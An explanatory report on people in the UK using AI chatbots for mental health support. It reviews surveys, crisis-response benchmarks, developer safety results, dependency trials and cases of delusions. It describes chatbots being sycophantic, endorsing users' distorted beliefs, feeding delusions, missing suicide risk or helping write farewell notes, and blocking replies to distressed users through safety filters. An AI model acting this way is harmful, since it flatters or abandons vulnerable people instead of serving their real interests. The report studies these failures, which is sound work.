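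Wonkhe argues that students use chatbots when no person is available, rather than in preference to people. It cites Cibyl's finding that 60% of respondents preferred in-person counselling and 19% preferred online counselling. Both options involve a human counsellor, however, so the figures don't show how many would choose a chatbot if a counsellor were available. Mind's figures suggest that a sizeable minority would, although 84% of its respondents thought it important to have access to a human alongside AI tools.

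Chatbots may be replacing friends more often than therapists. YouGov surveyed 5,058 people for BACP in February and March 2026. Among 16-to-24-year-olds, 31% had used AI instead of talking to a friend and 20% instead of speaking to a therapist. Cibyl also found that the share of its respondents who had talked to friends, partners or colleagues about their mental health fell from 57% in 2021 to 47% in 2026. That fall may have other causes, because ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022 and Cibyl's latest sample contains many more graduates and people over 25 than last year's. Therapy has not declined, according to BACP's *More people are choosing therapy*, which reports that 37% of UK adults have seen a therapist at some point, up from 33% in 2019.

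### Who uses chatbots most

Use varies most clearly with age. In Mental Health UK's poll, it peaked at 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and fell to 15% among those aged 55 and over. Findings on sex conflict. Mental Health UK found more use among men (42%) than women (33%), which the charity saw as hopeful because men have traditionally been less likely to seek help. But the Oxford Internet Institute found that women were more likely to use language models for personal and emotional support, and in the second RAND survey young women's odds of use were about twice those of young men. The evidence that chatbots reach men whom services miss is therefore weak.

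Surveys agree much more closely that chatbot use is higher among people in distress. At Bath, more than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used AI for mental health support, compared with a quarter overall. In Cibyl's study, the heaviest users were students and graduates with poor mental health or without good friends, and nine people wrote that they had relied on AI during a crisis. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for mental health support, rising to almost half of those in severe psychological distress. Neuroscience News describes a similar pattern among 675 American college students.

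Many of these people are also getting human help. In the second RAND survey, 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample. Sandle also reports that adolescents in England generally used AI alongside other sources of help rather than instead of them. If British adults behave similarly, chatbot use will be more common among practitioners' clients than among the general public.

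This makes any link between chatbot use and poor wellbeing hard to interpret. For example, a group of 1,000 students might include 100 with very low wellbeing. If 36% of those 100 and 24% of the other 900 use a chatbot, which roughly fits the Bath results, the group has 252 users. About 14% of the users have very low wellbeing, compared with fewer than 9% of the non-users, even though this example assumes the chatbot has had no effect on anyone.

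People seek a remedy because they are unwell, so those who use it are in worse health than those who do not. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. It could also hide a benefit, if chatbots helped distressed users somewhat but left them worse off than people who had never needed help. Harm from heavy use could produce the same pattern. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to know how people were doing before they started using a chatbot. A survey that measures use and wellbeing on the same day cannot establish that.

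## Wrong advice and missed danger when no clinician is involved

The two most common worries in the BPS survey, the lack of clinical oversight and inaccurate information, are parts of one problem. Practitioners also give bad advice and overlook signs of danger, but they usually see the client again and discuss their cases with colleagues, so they have several chances to notice a mistake. Somebody who follows a chatbot's advice without a clinician has only their own judgement to rely on, and distress can weaken it.

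To illustrate the value of asking twice with invented numbers, suppose that a practitioner and a chatbot each miss one in ten people who are thinking about suicide. If the practitioner asks again at the next appointment, with the same chance of missing it, only one in a hundred would be missed both times. The real gain is smaller, because a client who hides such thoughts one week will often hide them the next. For people who stop using the chatbot after one conversation, the figure stays at one in ten.

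### What clinical oversight involves

At a first appointment, a practitioner asks the client what is wrong, when it began, what has helped before, which medicines they take and how much they drink. The practitioner can also notice things the client does not mention, such as a flat voice or clothes that have become too big. A general-purpose chatbot often answers at once. It can ask questions too, but it usually has only what the user thinks is worth mentioning.

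The practitioner also asks about the risk of self-harm, suicide and violence at home, and about the safety of any children. Qualified people often judge the answers differently. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated the severity of risk in simulated conversations. Two clinicians rating the same conversation for suicide risk chose the same level only 65.7% of the time. Earlier research cited in the paper found that clinicians' unaided assessments miss many people who later attempt suicide. But a practitioner can decide that a client should not be alone tonight without being able to predict a suicide attempt. When a chatbot asks about risk, the user usually decides whether anything happens next.

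Next, the practitioner develops an explanation of why the client is struggling, which psychologists call a formulation. A man who once panicked on a bus and now walks everywhere may stay afraid because he never finds out that the bus is safe. If he has also lost weight and his heart races at rest, the practitioner may send him to his GP to rule out an overactive thyroid. A chatbot can offer an equally sensible explanation within seconds, but that explanation depends on what the user has typed. If the user begins with "my ADHD", the reply will probably be based on the assumption that the user has ADHD.

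At later sessions, the practitioner learns whether the advice worked and changes the plan if it did not. Some chatbots store earlier conversations and can return to the subject, but generally only if the user comes back. If a user stops writing, the company cannot tell whether they have recovered or become too ill to type.

Practitioners regularly describe their cases to a supervisor, who may notice that they have been avoiding a difficult subject with a client. Developers also check their chatbots with test conversations and automatic monitoring, but this does not give the user someone who knows their case.

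Safeguarding procedures apply when somebody may come to serious harm. If a 15-year-old tells a school counsellor that her stepfather hits her, the counsellor will tell the staff member responsible for child protection, who can involve social workers. Vowels and colleagues point out that general-purpose chatbots usually cannot verify a user's identity or location, contact suitable services or confirm that the user received help.

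The nearest equivalent in ChatGPT is OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, which relies on somebody the user knows. A friend or relative has neither the training nor the professional duties of a practitioner. Automatic alerts could also do harm. In the girl's case, a message to her home might reach her stepfather.

Much of a therapist's work takes place outside the conversation. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford University, reviewed ten American and British documents that guide therapists. Nine cover managing medication, seven cover housing and five cover sending a client to hospital when necessary. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss all of these but cannot normally arrange them.

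These checks can fail even when a person has a practitioner. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death. She did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Clinicians can only respond to what they know, and many clients do not tell their therapist that they use AI.

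### How a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model produces false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same way as true ones, by predicting likely words without checking the result against a reliable source. The likely answer is usually right when many good texts cover a question, but when the texts are few, outdated or contradictory, the model still produces a plausible sentence that may be false.

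*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites papers that trace hallucinations to missing training data and outdated medical sources. According to some of these papers, the problem may be worse for people who do not write in English, because the models were trained on less text in other languages. Users may be slow to notice errors if they trust the chatbot because it talks like a person.

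An answer can also be true in general but wrong for the person who asked. Suppose a woman asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressant now that she feels better, and the chatbot correctly replies that many people stop once they have recovered. If she takes this as permission to stop tomorrow, she may have withdrawal symptoms, and her depression may return. Her doctor would check which drug she takes, how long she has taken it and what happened the last time she stopped, and would probably reduce the dose gradually. A good chatbot reply would tell her to speak to the doctor first, but if the chatbot leaves that out, nobody else is there to tell her.

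Doctors have found similar omissions in chatbots' answers about physical health. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the medical journal eClinicalMedicine, describes chatbots that called heartburn probably harmless without considering the patient's history and left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage. The examples apparently come from a study by Rachel Draelos and colleagues in which 16 physicians assessed 888 answers from four chatbots. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), the physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics, and developers have since released newer models, so these rates are weak evidence about mental health advice today.

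### How a chatbot can miss danger

A chatbot can reply without saying anything false and still miss that the user is in danger. For example, a man might tell a chatbot over a fortnight that his business has failed, that he has stopped seeing friends, and that his brother would have less to worry about without him. Without ever mentioning suicide, he might then ask one evening for help writing a note asking his brother to take his dog for good, and add that he wants everything settled by Friday.

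In a poor reply, the chatbot writes a warm note, suggests adding the vet's number, and wishes him well with his fresh start. In a better one, it offers to help with the note but first brings up his remark about his brother and the Friday deadline, and asks, "Are you thinking about ending your life?" If he says yes or avoids the question, it asks whether he is safe now and who could be with him tonight. It gives him the Samaritans' number, 116 123, tells him to call 999 if he might act on his thoughts, and offers to help him tell his brother how he feels. If he is only moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, he can say so and the chatbot will write the note.

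The chatbot could also fail him by giving him only a helpline number and ending the conversation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that withdrawing when somebody mentions suicide can leave them feeling dismissed or abandoned and discourage them from seeking further help.

The program can easily give the poor reply because the man's last message is an ordinary writing request, and developers train models to carry out such requests well. The request becomes a warning sign when read with a few sentences he wrote earlier, which may be a tiny part of a long conversation. If he wrote them in a separate conversation, the program may not receive them at all.

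OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes both difficulties. To address the second, the company uses "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

Making a chatbot more sensitive to possible warning signs also has a drawback. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because such messages are rare, a chatbot that treated every mention of giving away a pet as a warning sign would question many people who were simply moving house. One gentle question does little harm, but users who are asked it repeatedly may stop mentioning anything personal.

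### What tests of crisis responses have found

The 2025 study by Moore and colleagues is probably the best-known evidence against using chatbots as therapists. To test for stigma, the researchers gave five models descriptions of invented people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. They then asked questions such as whether the model would willingly work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%, while no model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. The researchers acknowledge that questionnaire answers may not predict how a model treats a user.

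Their other experiment used ten messages that showed symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or mania. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Five chatbots that the public could use for therapy did so only about half the time. But with only ten messages, a single reply moved a chatbot's score by ten percentage points. The models are also from 2024 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

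In another early test, researchers put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, HealthDay reported. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish levels of risk. A practitioner's judgement matters most in that middle range, because the right response is less obvious.

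Three larger tests appeared between August and October 2026. One came from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Vowels and colleagues, most of them at British universities, produced another, K-Bench. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reported the third, by Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. All three teams used simulated users and had language models score most of the replies, after checking the models' scoring against human ratings.

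| Test | Models | Conversations | What the scores cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 77 variants from May 2024 to July 2026 | Over 50,000, with 157 simulated users | 14 behaviours around suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania |
| Vowels and colleagues | 33 models in 125 configurations | 200 cases of up to 20 turns | Suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse |
| Rein and colleagues | 25 models | 718, nearly all with one or three user messages | Seven aspects of support in suicide and self-harm crises |

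Transluce offers the clearest evidence of progress because it tested old and new models with the same simulated users. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than earlier models. Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with farewell notes, or with creative writing whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. The invented man with the dog is a similar case.

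Vowels and colleagues also found that most models performed well. On a scale of 0 to 100, the 125 configurations averaged 99.8 for clinical judgement, and scores for supportive conversation were consistently high. Scores for exploring risk averaged only 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. This category covers asking how immediate the danger is, what contributes to it and what protects the person. A user may therefore feel well supported by a chatbot that has not found out how much danger they are in.

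Simple remedies did not reliably help. Instructing models to act therapeutically improved the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and worsened it in 37, although some weak models improved a lot. Letting models reason for longer brought no improvement on average.

K-Bench may somewhat overstate the models' performance. If a conversation ended before the model reached safety planning, the scoring left that item out instead of counting it as a failure, so a high score does not show that a model can complete a safety plan. Another language model, GPT-4o, played the patients. The researchers compared its messages with those of real users, but only in conversations without risk, because the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk. They therefore have no direct evidence that the simulated suicidal patients talk like real ones. Two of the researchers were also at a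 company, Kivira Health, when they did the work.

Rein and colleagues set a stricter standard. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and revised a list of criteria for each conversation, such as naming a particular crisis service. They gave more weight to the most important criteria. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Model replies were rarely harmful or preachy, but the median model met only 46% of the de-escalation criteria, meaning that it often did too little to calm the crisis.

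In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it then missed at least one step towards practical help that the clinicians had specified. The help was usually incomplete or too general rather than missing altogether. When the researchers examined 200 of these conversations, they found that models still offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Models offered no route in the other 5.5%, which implies that about 2% of recognised crises (5.5% of 35.3%) ended without any pointer to another person.

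The published counts also imply that models met every recognition criterion in only about 68% of the scored conversations. Some of the other replies may have been adequate, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply must name the user's distress or can show understanding in other ways. The judges also scored only the final reply, so a model lost credit if it had raised the danger earlier but not in that reply. This may be one reason models look weaker here than in K-Bench, which scores the whole conversation.

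The scoring also favoured long answers. Muse Spark's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length would move it from first place to seventh. Someone in a crisis may not read such a long reply. The researchers found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Their criteria also assume American crisis services, so a model could earn full marks for giving an American number that would not help a user in Leeds.

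Safety filters also caused errors. One model returned no answer in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where the user was planning suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given the model credit for all of these missing answers.

The evidence on long conversations is weaker. Models scored 68.5% in conversations with several user messages and 74.2% in those with one, but the longer cases may have been harder. Rein and colleagues also tried to find when replies deteriorate but gave up because clinicians barely agreed about individual turns. In a separate exercise, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with one small Google model and found a violation in 18. The testers were deliberately trying to make the model fail, so this rate does not estimate how often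 ordinary users would encounter violations.

### Developers' own safeguards and results

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show crisis services for the user's country. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released that August. The company chose conversations likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. Experts who rated replies for the company agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so some clinicians would object to replies even from a model with a perfect score.

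The May 2026 changes addressed danger that emerges gradually. OpenAI says that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the signs were spread over separate conversations. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports further significant gains in conversations where typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

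Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of requests that involved clear risk. Those rates exclude ambiguous cases, such as indirect expressions of distress, which the company tests separately.

Newer models are not always safer. In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In September, Mythos 5.1 again had mixed results, this time across a wider range of safety tests, and Anthropic again found that the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

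Yet Fable 5 had the highest risk score of all the configurations in K-Bench. A model can explore risk better than its rivals and still be worse than its predecessor in some other respect, so no single test is enough to determine whether it is safe.

The system prompt also matters for products that other companies build on these models. A small firm's wellbeing app may use the same model as claude.ai but with the firm's own instructions, so the correction in claude.ai's system prompt would not automatically carry over. However, Transluce found that developers' own chatbot apps were not generally safer than the versions they supply to other companies, apart from the banners that show crisis services. Both findings can be true if a system prompt fixes a particular weakness without changing most of a model's behaviour.

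Developers have better access to real conversations than outside researchers, but they choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Their claims of improvement are more credible because Transluce independently found a similar trend, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it some help, including special access to their systems.

### How often people come to harm

These tests measure replies to simulated people. To work out how many real people come to harm, researchers would also need to know how often a bad reply changes what someone does and how often another person steps in first. On the rough estimate given earlier, about 24,000 people in the UK have ChatGPT conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If 1% of them received a seriously inadequate reply, that would be 240 people a week. Some would ignore the reply, some would also talk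 to a friend, and some might be worse off, but no study shows the proportions.

The broadest survey of the research, by Diel and colleagues, confirms how little is known about this. They searched for studies of mental health harms from chatbots based on large language models and selected 119 of 3,137 papers. They list 22 types of harm, drawn from 32 conceptual papers, which discuss what could go wrong without measuring it. Thirteen of those papers mention data security and privacy, 12 mention hallucinations and nine mention sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. These counts reflect researchers' worries, much as the BPS percentages reflect practitioners' worries, so a harm discussed in 12 papers is not necessarily more common than one discussed in a single paper.

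Another 29 of the 119 papers collected evidence on the use of chatbots for mental health support. Of these, 18 tested chatbots' replies to invented cases, and only two studied conversations between patients and chatbots. Diel and colleagues conclude that chatbots can respond inappropriately in high-risk situations, and that nobody has established how far such replies damage users' mental health. The one survey in this group suggested that regular users rarely encounter harmful content. It leaves the most serious cases uncertain, because it can easily miss people who stopped using chatbots after a bad experience and cannot include anyone who died.

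## Agreement, over-reliance and isolation

A chatbot could give accurate information, recognise every emergency and still leave someone worse off. The BPS survey's figures on over-reliance (80%) and wellbeing (76%) reflect this fear, as does the member's remark about isolation that Newton quoted. Such harm would build up over weeks or months, so tests of individual replies cannot detect it.

### How training on approval favours agreement

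The training on human preferences that makes a chatbot helpful can also make it too agreeable. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer by giving each a score. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If the people comparing answers slightly prefer those that agree with the user, agreement raises the score even when the user is wrong. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

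Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a small preference can grow. In the usual method, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × score), where β represents how hard the developers push for high scores, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

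In an invented example, a user writes that all their colleagues dislike them. Before this training, the model agrees in 40% of its replies and questions the belief in the rest. If people prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time, it scores about 0.41 higher than the questioning one. Assuming all agreeing replies get the same score, the trained model will agree in 50% of replies with β at 1, 69% with β at 3, and 84% with β at 5. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the chatbot agree much more often.

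The same mathematics implies that training makes a model agree less if raters reward corrections. But Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in the models and datasets they examined. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o.

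Training on people's approval only partly explains why models agree with users. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Even models with no training on preferences moved towards a wrong answer when somebody suggested it in the question, and they moved further if that person was a professor. But they mostly kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

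Every version with further training gave way to that objection more often. Some of these versions had been trained only on example answers, not yet on human preferences, so the examples may also teach a model to back down. If larger chatbots behave similarly in personal conversations, a client who dislikes a challenging reply may be able to make the chatbot withdraw it by objecting once.

### Why therapy needs disagreement

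A client might tell a therapist that everyone at a party found him boring. The therapist can accept that the evening was painful and still ask what he saw that made him think so. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the two might plan a test, such as talking to one person at the next party without rehearsing every sentence. The client may discover that the conversation goes reasonably well, or that an awkward one is bearable. If the therapist agreed that people find him boring, the client would have little reason to try the test.

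*Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap as patients increasingly turn to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the same concern in the American Psychological Association's survey. A chatbot's agreement feels good, but it can confirm the distorted thoughts that keep a person distressed. A quarter of the psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots called those conversations unhealthy.

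Reassurance is a particular problem in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Someone who fears they left the gas on may repeatedly ask a partner whether it is off, and each answer calms them only briefly. Therapists therefore help clients to tolerate the doubt without asking, whereas a chatbot will answer every time. Mind quotes Lily Shervington, a 26-year-old mindfulness teacher with OCD, who objects to another feature of chatbots, the constant questions they ask users. She thinks these trap people in further loops of thought. This is one person's account, but the feature is easy to change.

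Validation is not harmful in itself. Most therapists tell clients that their feelings make sense, and someone who is ashamed of panicking may badly need to hear it. Validation becomes a problem when a chatbot also endorses the conclusion a person has drawn from the feeling. The 68% of American psychologists who had seen patients feel supported or validated by a chatbot could have been describing either kind of response.

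In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The models did so about 50% more often than people who answered similar requests for advice. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. Forum votes are a rough standard, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

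### The feared loop, step by step

A socially anxious man makes a joke at lunch and nobody laughs. That evening he asks a chatbot whether his colleagues think he is strange. It replies that they have probably forgotten the joke, and he feels better. On Friday his colleagues invite him to dinner. He asks the chatbot whether it would be rude to stay at home, and it replies that looking after himself is perfectly reasonable. He stays at home and feels relieved again.

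Both replies are kind and plausible, and they might do no harm to someone else. But this man has not found out how the dinner would have gone, so he will fear the next one just as much. His colleagues may also invite him less often, and with fewer people to talk to, he has more reason to open the chatbot.

A simple test for sycophancy could miss the first reply, because the chatbot disagreed when the man said he had embarrassed himself. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model can contradict a user and still tell them what they want to hear.

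Researchers have tested some parts of this loop much better than others:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot endorses his choices more readily than people would | Measured in 11 models |
| He feels better straight after the conversation | Randomised experiments |
| He becomes attached and wants to return | Randomised experiments |
| He spends less time with people | Correlation with heavier use |
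| His wellbeing falls over the following months | Correlation, with very small effects |
| Reassurance from the chatbot keeps his social anxiety going | Inferred from how therapists understand anxiety |

The trials described here recruited from the general population rather than from people with social anxiety, so they test parts of the loop in people who may be less prone to it.

### Relief, attachment and the wish to return

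*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another student chosen at random. The student pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given the human partners an advantage.

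Cheng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's agreement makes people want to use it again. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to be sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts and recorded only intentions, so the experiment doesn't show how many participants later apologised.

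In a longer trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited the 2,028 UK adults whose answers gave the AI Security Institute its estimate that a third had used AI for emotional purposes. Participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged a relationship. They randomly assigned each person a version and either emotional or political topics to discuss.

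At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. That advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session, but their attachment did not decline. Averaged over the month, those with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. The researchers defined reliance as wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it said. People who discussed emotional topics scored nearly 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened during the month. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so this result is some of the best support for the practitioners' worry about over-reliance.

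Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the warm version was combined with emotional topics, it was one more in every 11. But the pattern falls well short of a clinical diagnosis, since the researchers inferred it from four weeks of ratings, and it also occurred among people who had the cold versions.

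The trial gives less support to the claim that chatbots harm wellbeing. After a month, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions, and the margin of error rules out all but very small average differences. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

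This small gap may mean that daily emotional conversations brought no lasting benefit, rather than did harm. A separate group had only one conversation with the chatbot, and a month later their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional topics every weekday. However, people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and results from ten minutes a day are weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

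### The four-week study by MIT and OpenAI

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the 11 authors worked at OpenAI and the others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one. Separately, they randomly assigned them to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

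The clearest randomised result is that a more engaging design made people use ChatGPT for longer. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed.

The other differences between the groups are small. For equal time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but the difference in loneliness was only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. People given personal topics scored 0.03 higher on loneliness than those who chose their own topics, but they were also slightly less dependent, which fits poorly with the British finding that emotional topics increased reliance. Adjusting for time also makes these comparisons weaker evidence, because the format itself changed how long people talked.

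The finding that most directly supports the BPS's worry is a correlation. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, depended on it more and had more problems controlling their use. The researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable each person was at the start, but they did not assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week, for example, might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

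The study also cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### A year with an AI companion

Four weeks may be too short for friendships to weaken. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so and to confide in it more.

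Heavier users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The BPS member feared this pattern, but the links were weak. A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, a difference too small to notice in an individual client.

The order of events is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and final wellbeing in the same survey, so a shrinking social life could have led people to the chatbot. How much people used it at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have included those who had suffered most or recovered fully. Character.AI users may also differ from people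 who ask ChatGPT about a bad day at work.

The worry about isolation is reasonable, since heavy use was associated with less human contact in both the American trial and the Character.AI survey. Researchers could test whether chatbots cause isolation by asking randomly chosen heavy users to cut down and seeing whether they spend more time with people.

### Delusions and "AI psychosis"

The most serious fear about agreement is for people who are losing touch with reality. If someone believes that a stranger on the train is following them, a friend may doubt it or suggest seeing a doctor, but a sycophantic chatbot may accept it and help them look for more evidence. Journalists and some clinicians call the result "AI psychosis", although it is not a recognised diagnosis. The term often refers to delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disordered thinking.

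In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists in San Francisco, published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the idea and assured her she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping very little and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

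In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because staff record chatbot use only if they hear about it and think it worth noting. The records also cannot establish that chatbot use caused the harm.

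Other estimates describe only how often delusions and chatbot use occur together. OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users covers signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, and the American psychologists' 15% includes distorted thinking much milder than psychosis.

Some chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. Each year, about 30 in every 100,000 people in England develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. At that rate, the UK's 16 million ChatGPT users would include nearly 5,000 new cases a year. Many of them would probably discuss their beliefs with ChatGPT, just as earlier patients built delusions around radio and television.

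Clinicians disagree about whether chatbots can cause psychosis or only feed an illness that already exists or was about to begin. The American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) keeps the term in quotation marks but describes the harm as "AI-induced", which implies that AI causes it. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit with a narrower claim, in which a man who already had bipolar disorder and delusions alleges that ChatGPT made them worse.

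The published cases better fit the narrower claim that chatbots can make an episode longer or more severe. Someone can lose sleep talking to a chatbot that replies at any hour, and a chatbot that agrees with them can remove the doubt that might have led them to a doctor. To show that chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, researchers would need to compare new cases among similar users and non-users, or find an increase in psychosis that other causes do not explain.

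Ordinary users' beliefs can also shift. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm version of the chatbot for a month became more inclined to believe that AI is really conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect. Most people still rejected the idea after the month, and that belief is not a delusion.

### Mind's safeguarding concerns

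The charity Mind provides a rare British figure based on reported incidents. It says it received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, but that AI-related harm through mental health support accounted for nearly 10% of all concerns between January and early July that year. A safeguarding concern starts an assessment but does not establish what caused the danger.

Mind gives the percentage without the number of reports, so the concerns involving AI in that time could be about five out of 50 or about 100 out of 1,000. A jump from zero can also reflect a change in recording, since staff may have filed similar cases under suicide risk or online harm before they thought of AI as a possible danger. Mind published the figure as it launched a commission that will campaign for stronger regulation, so it had a reason to draw attention to the rise.

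Even so, the figure adds to the BPS survey, because each of Mind's concerns presumably involves a particular person. Monthly counts, with a short description of what happened, would show whether these people had received dangerous advice, become dependent on a chatbot or developed delusions.

### Raine v. OpenAI

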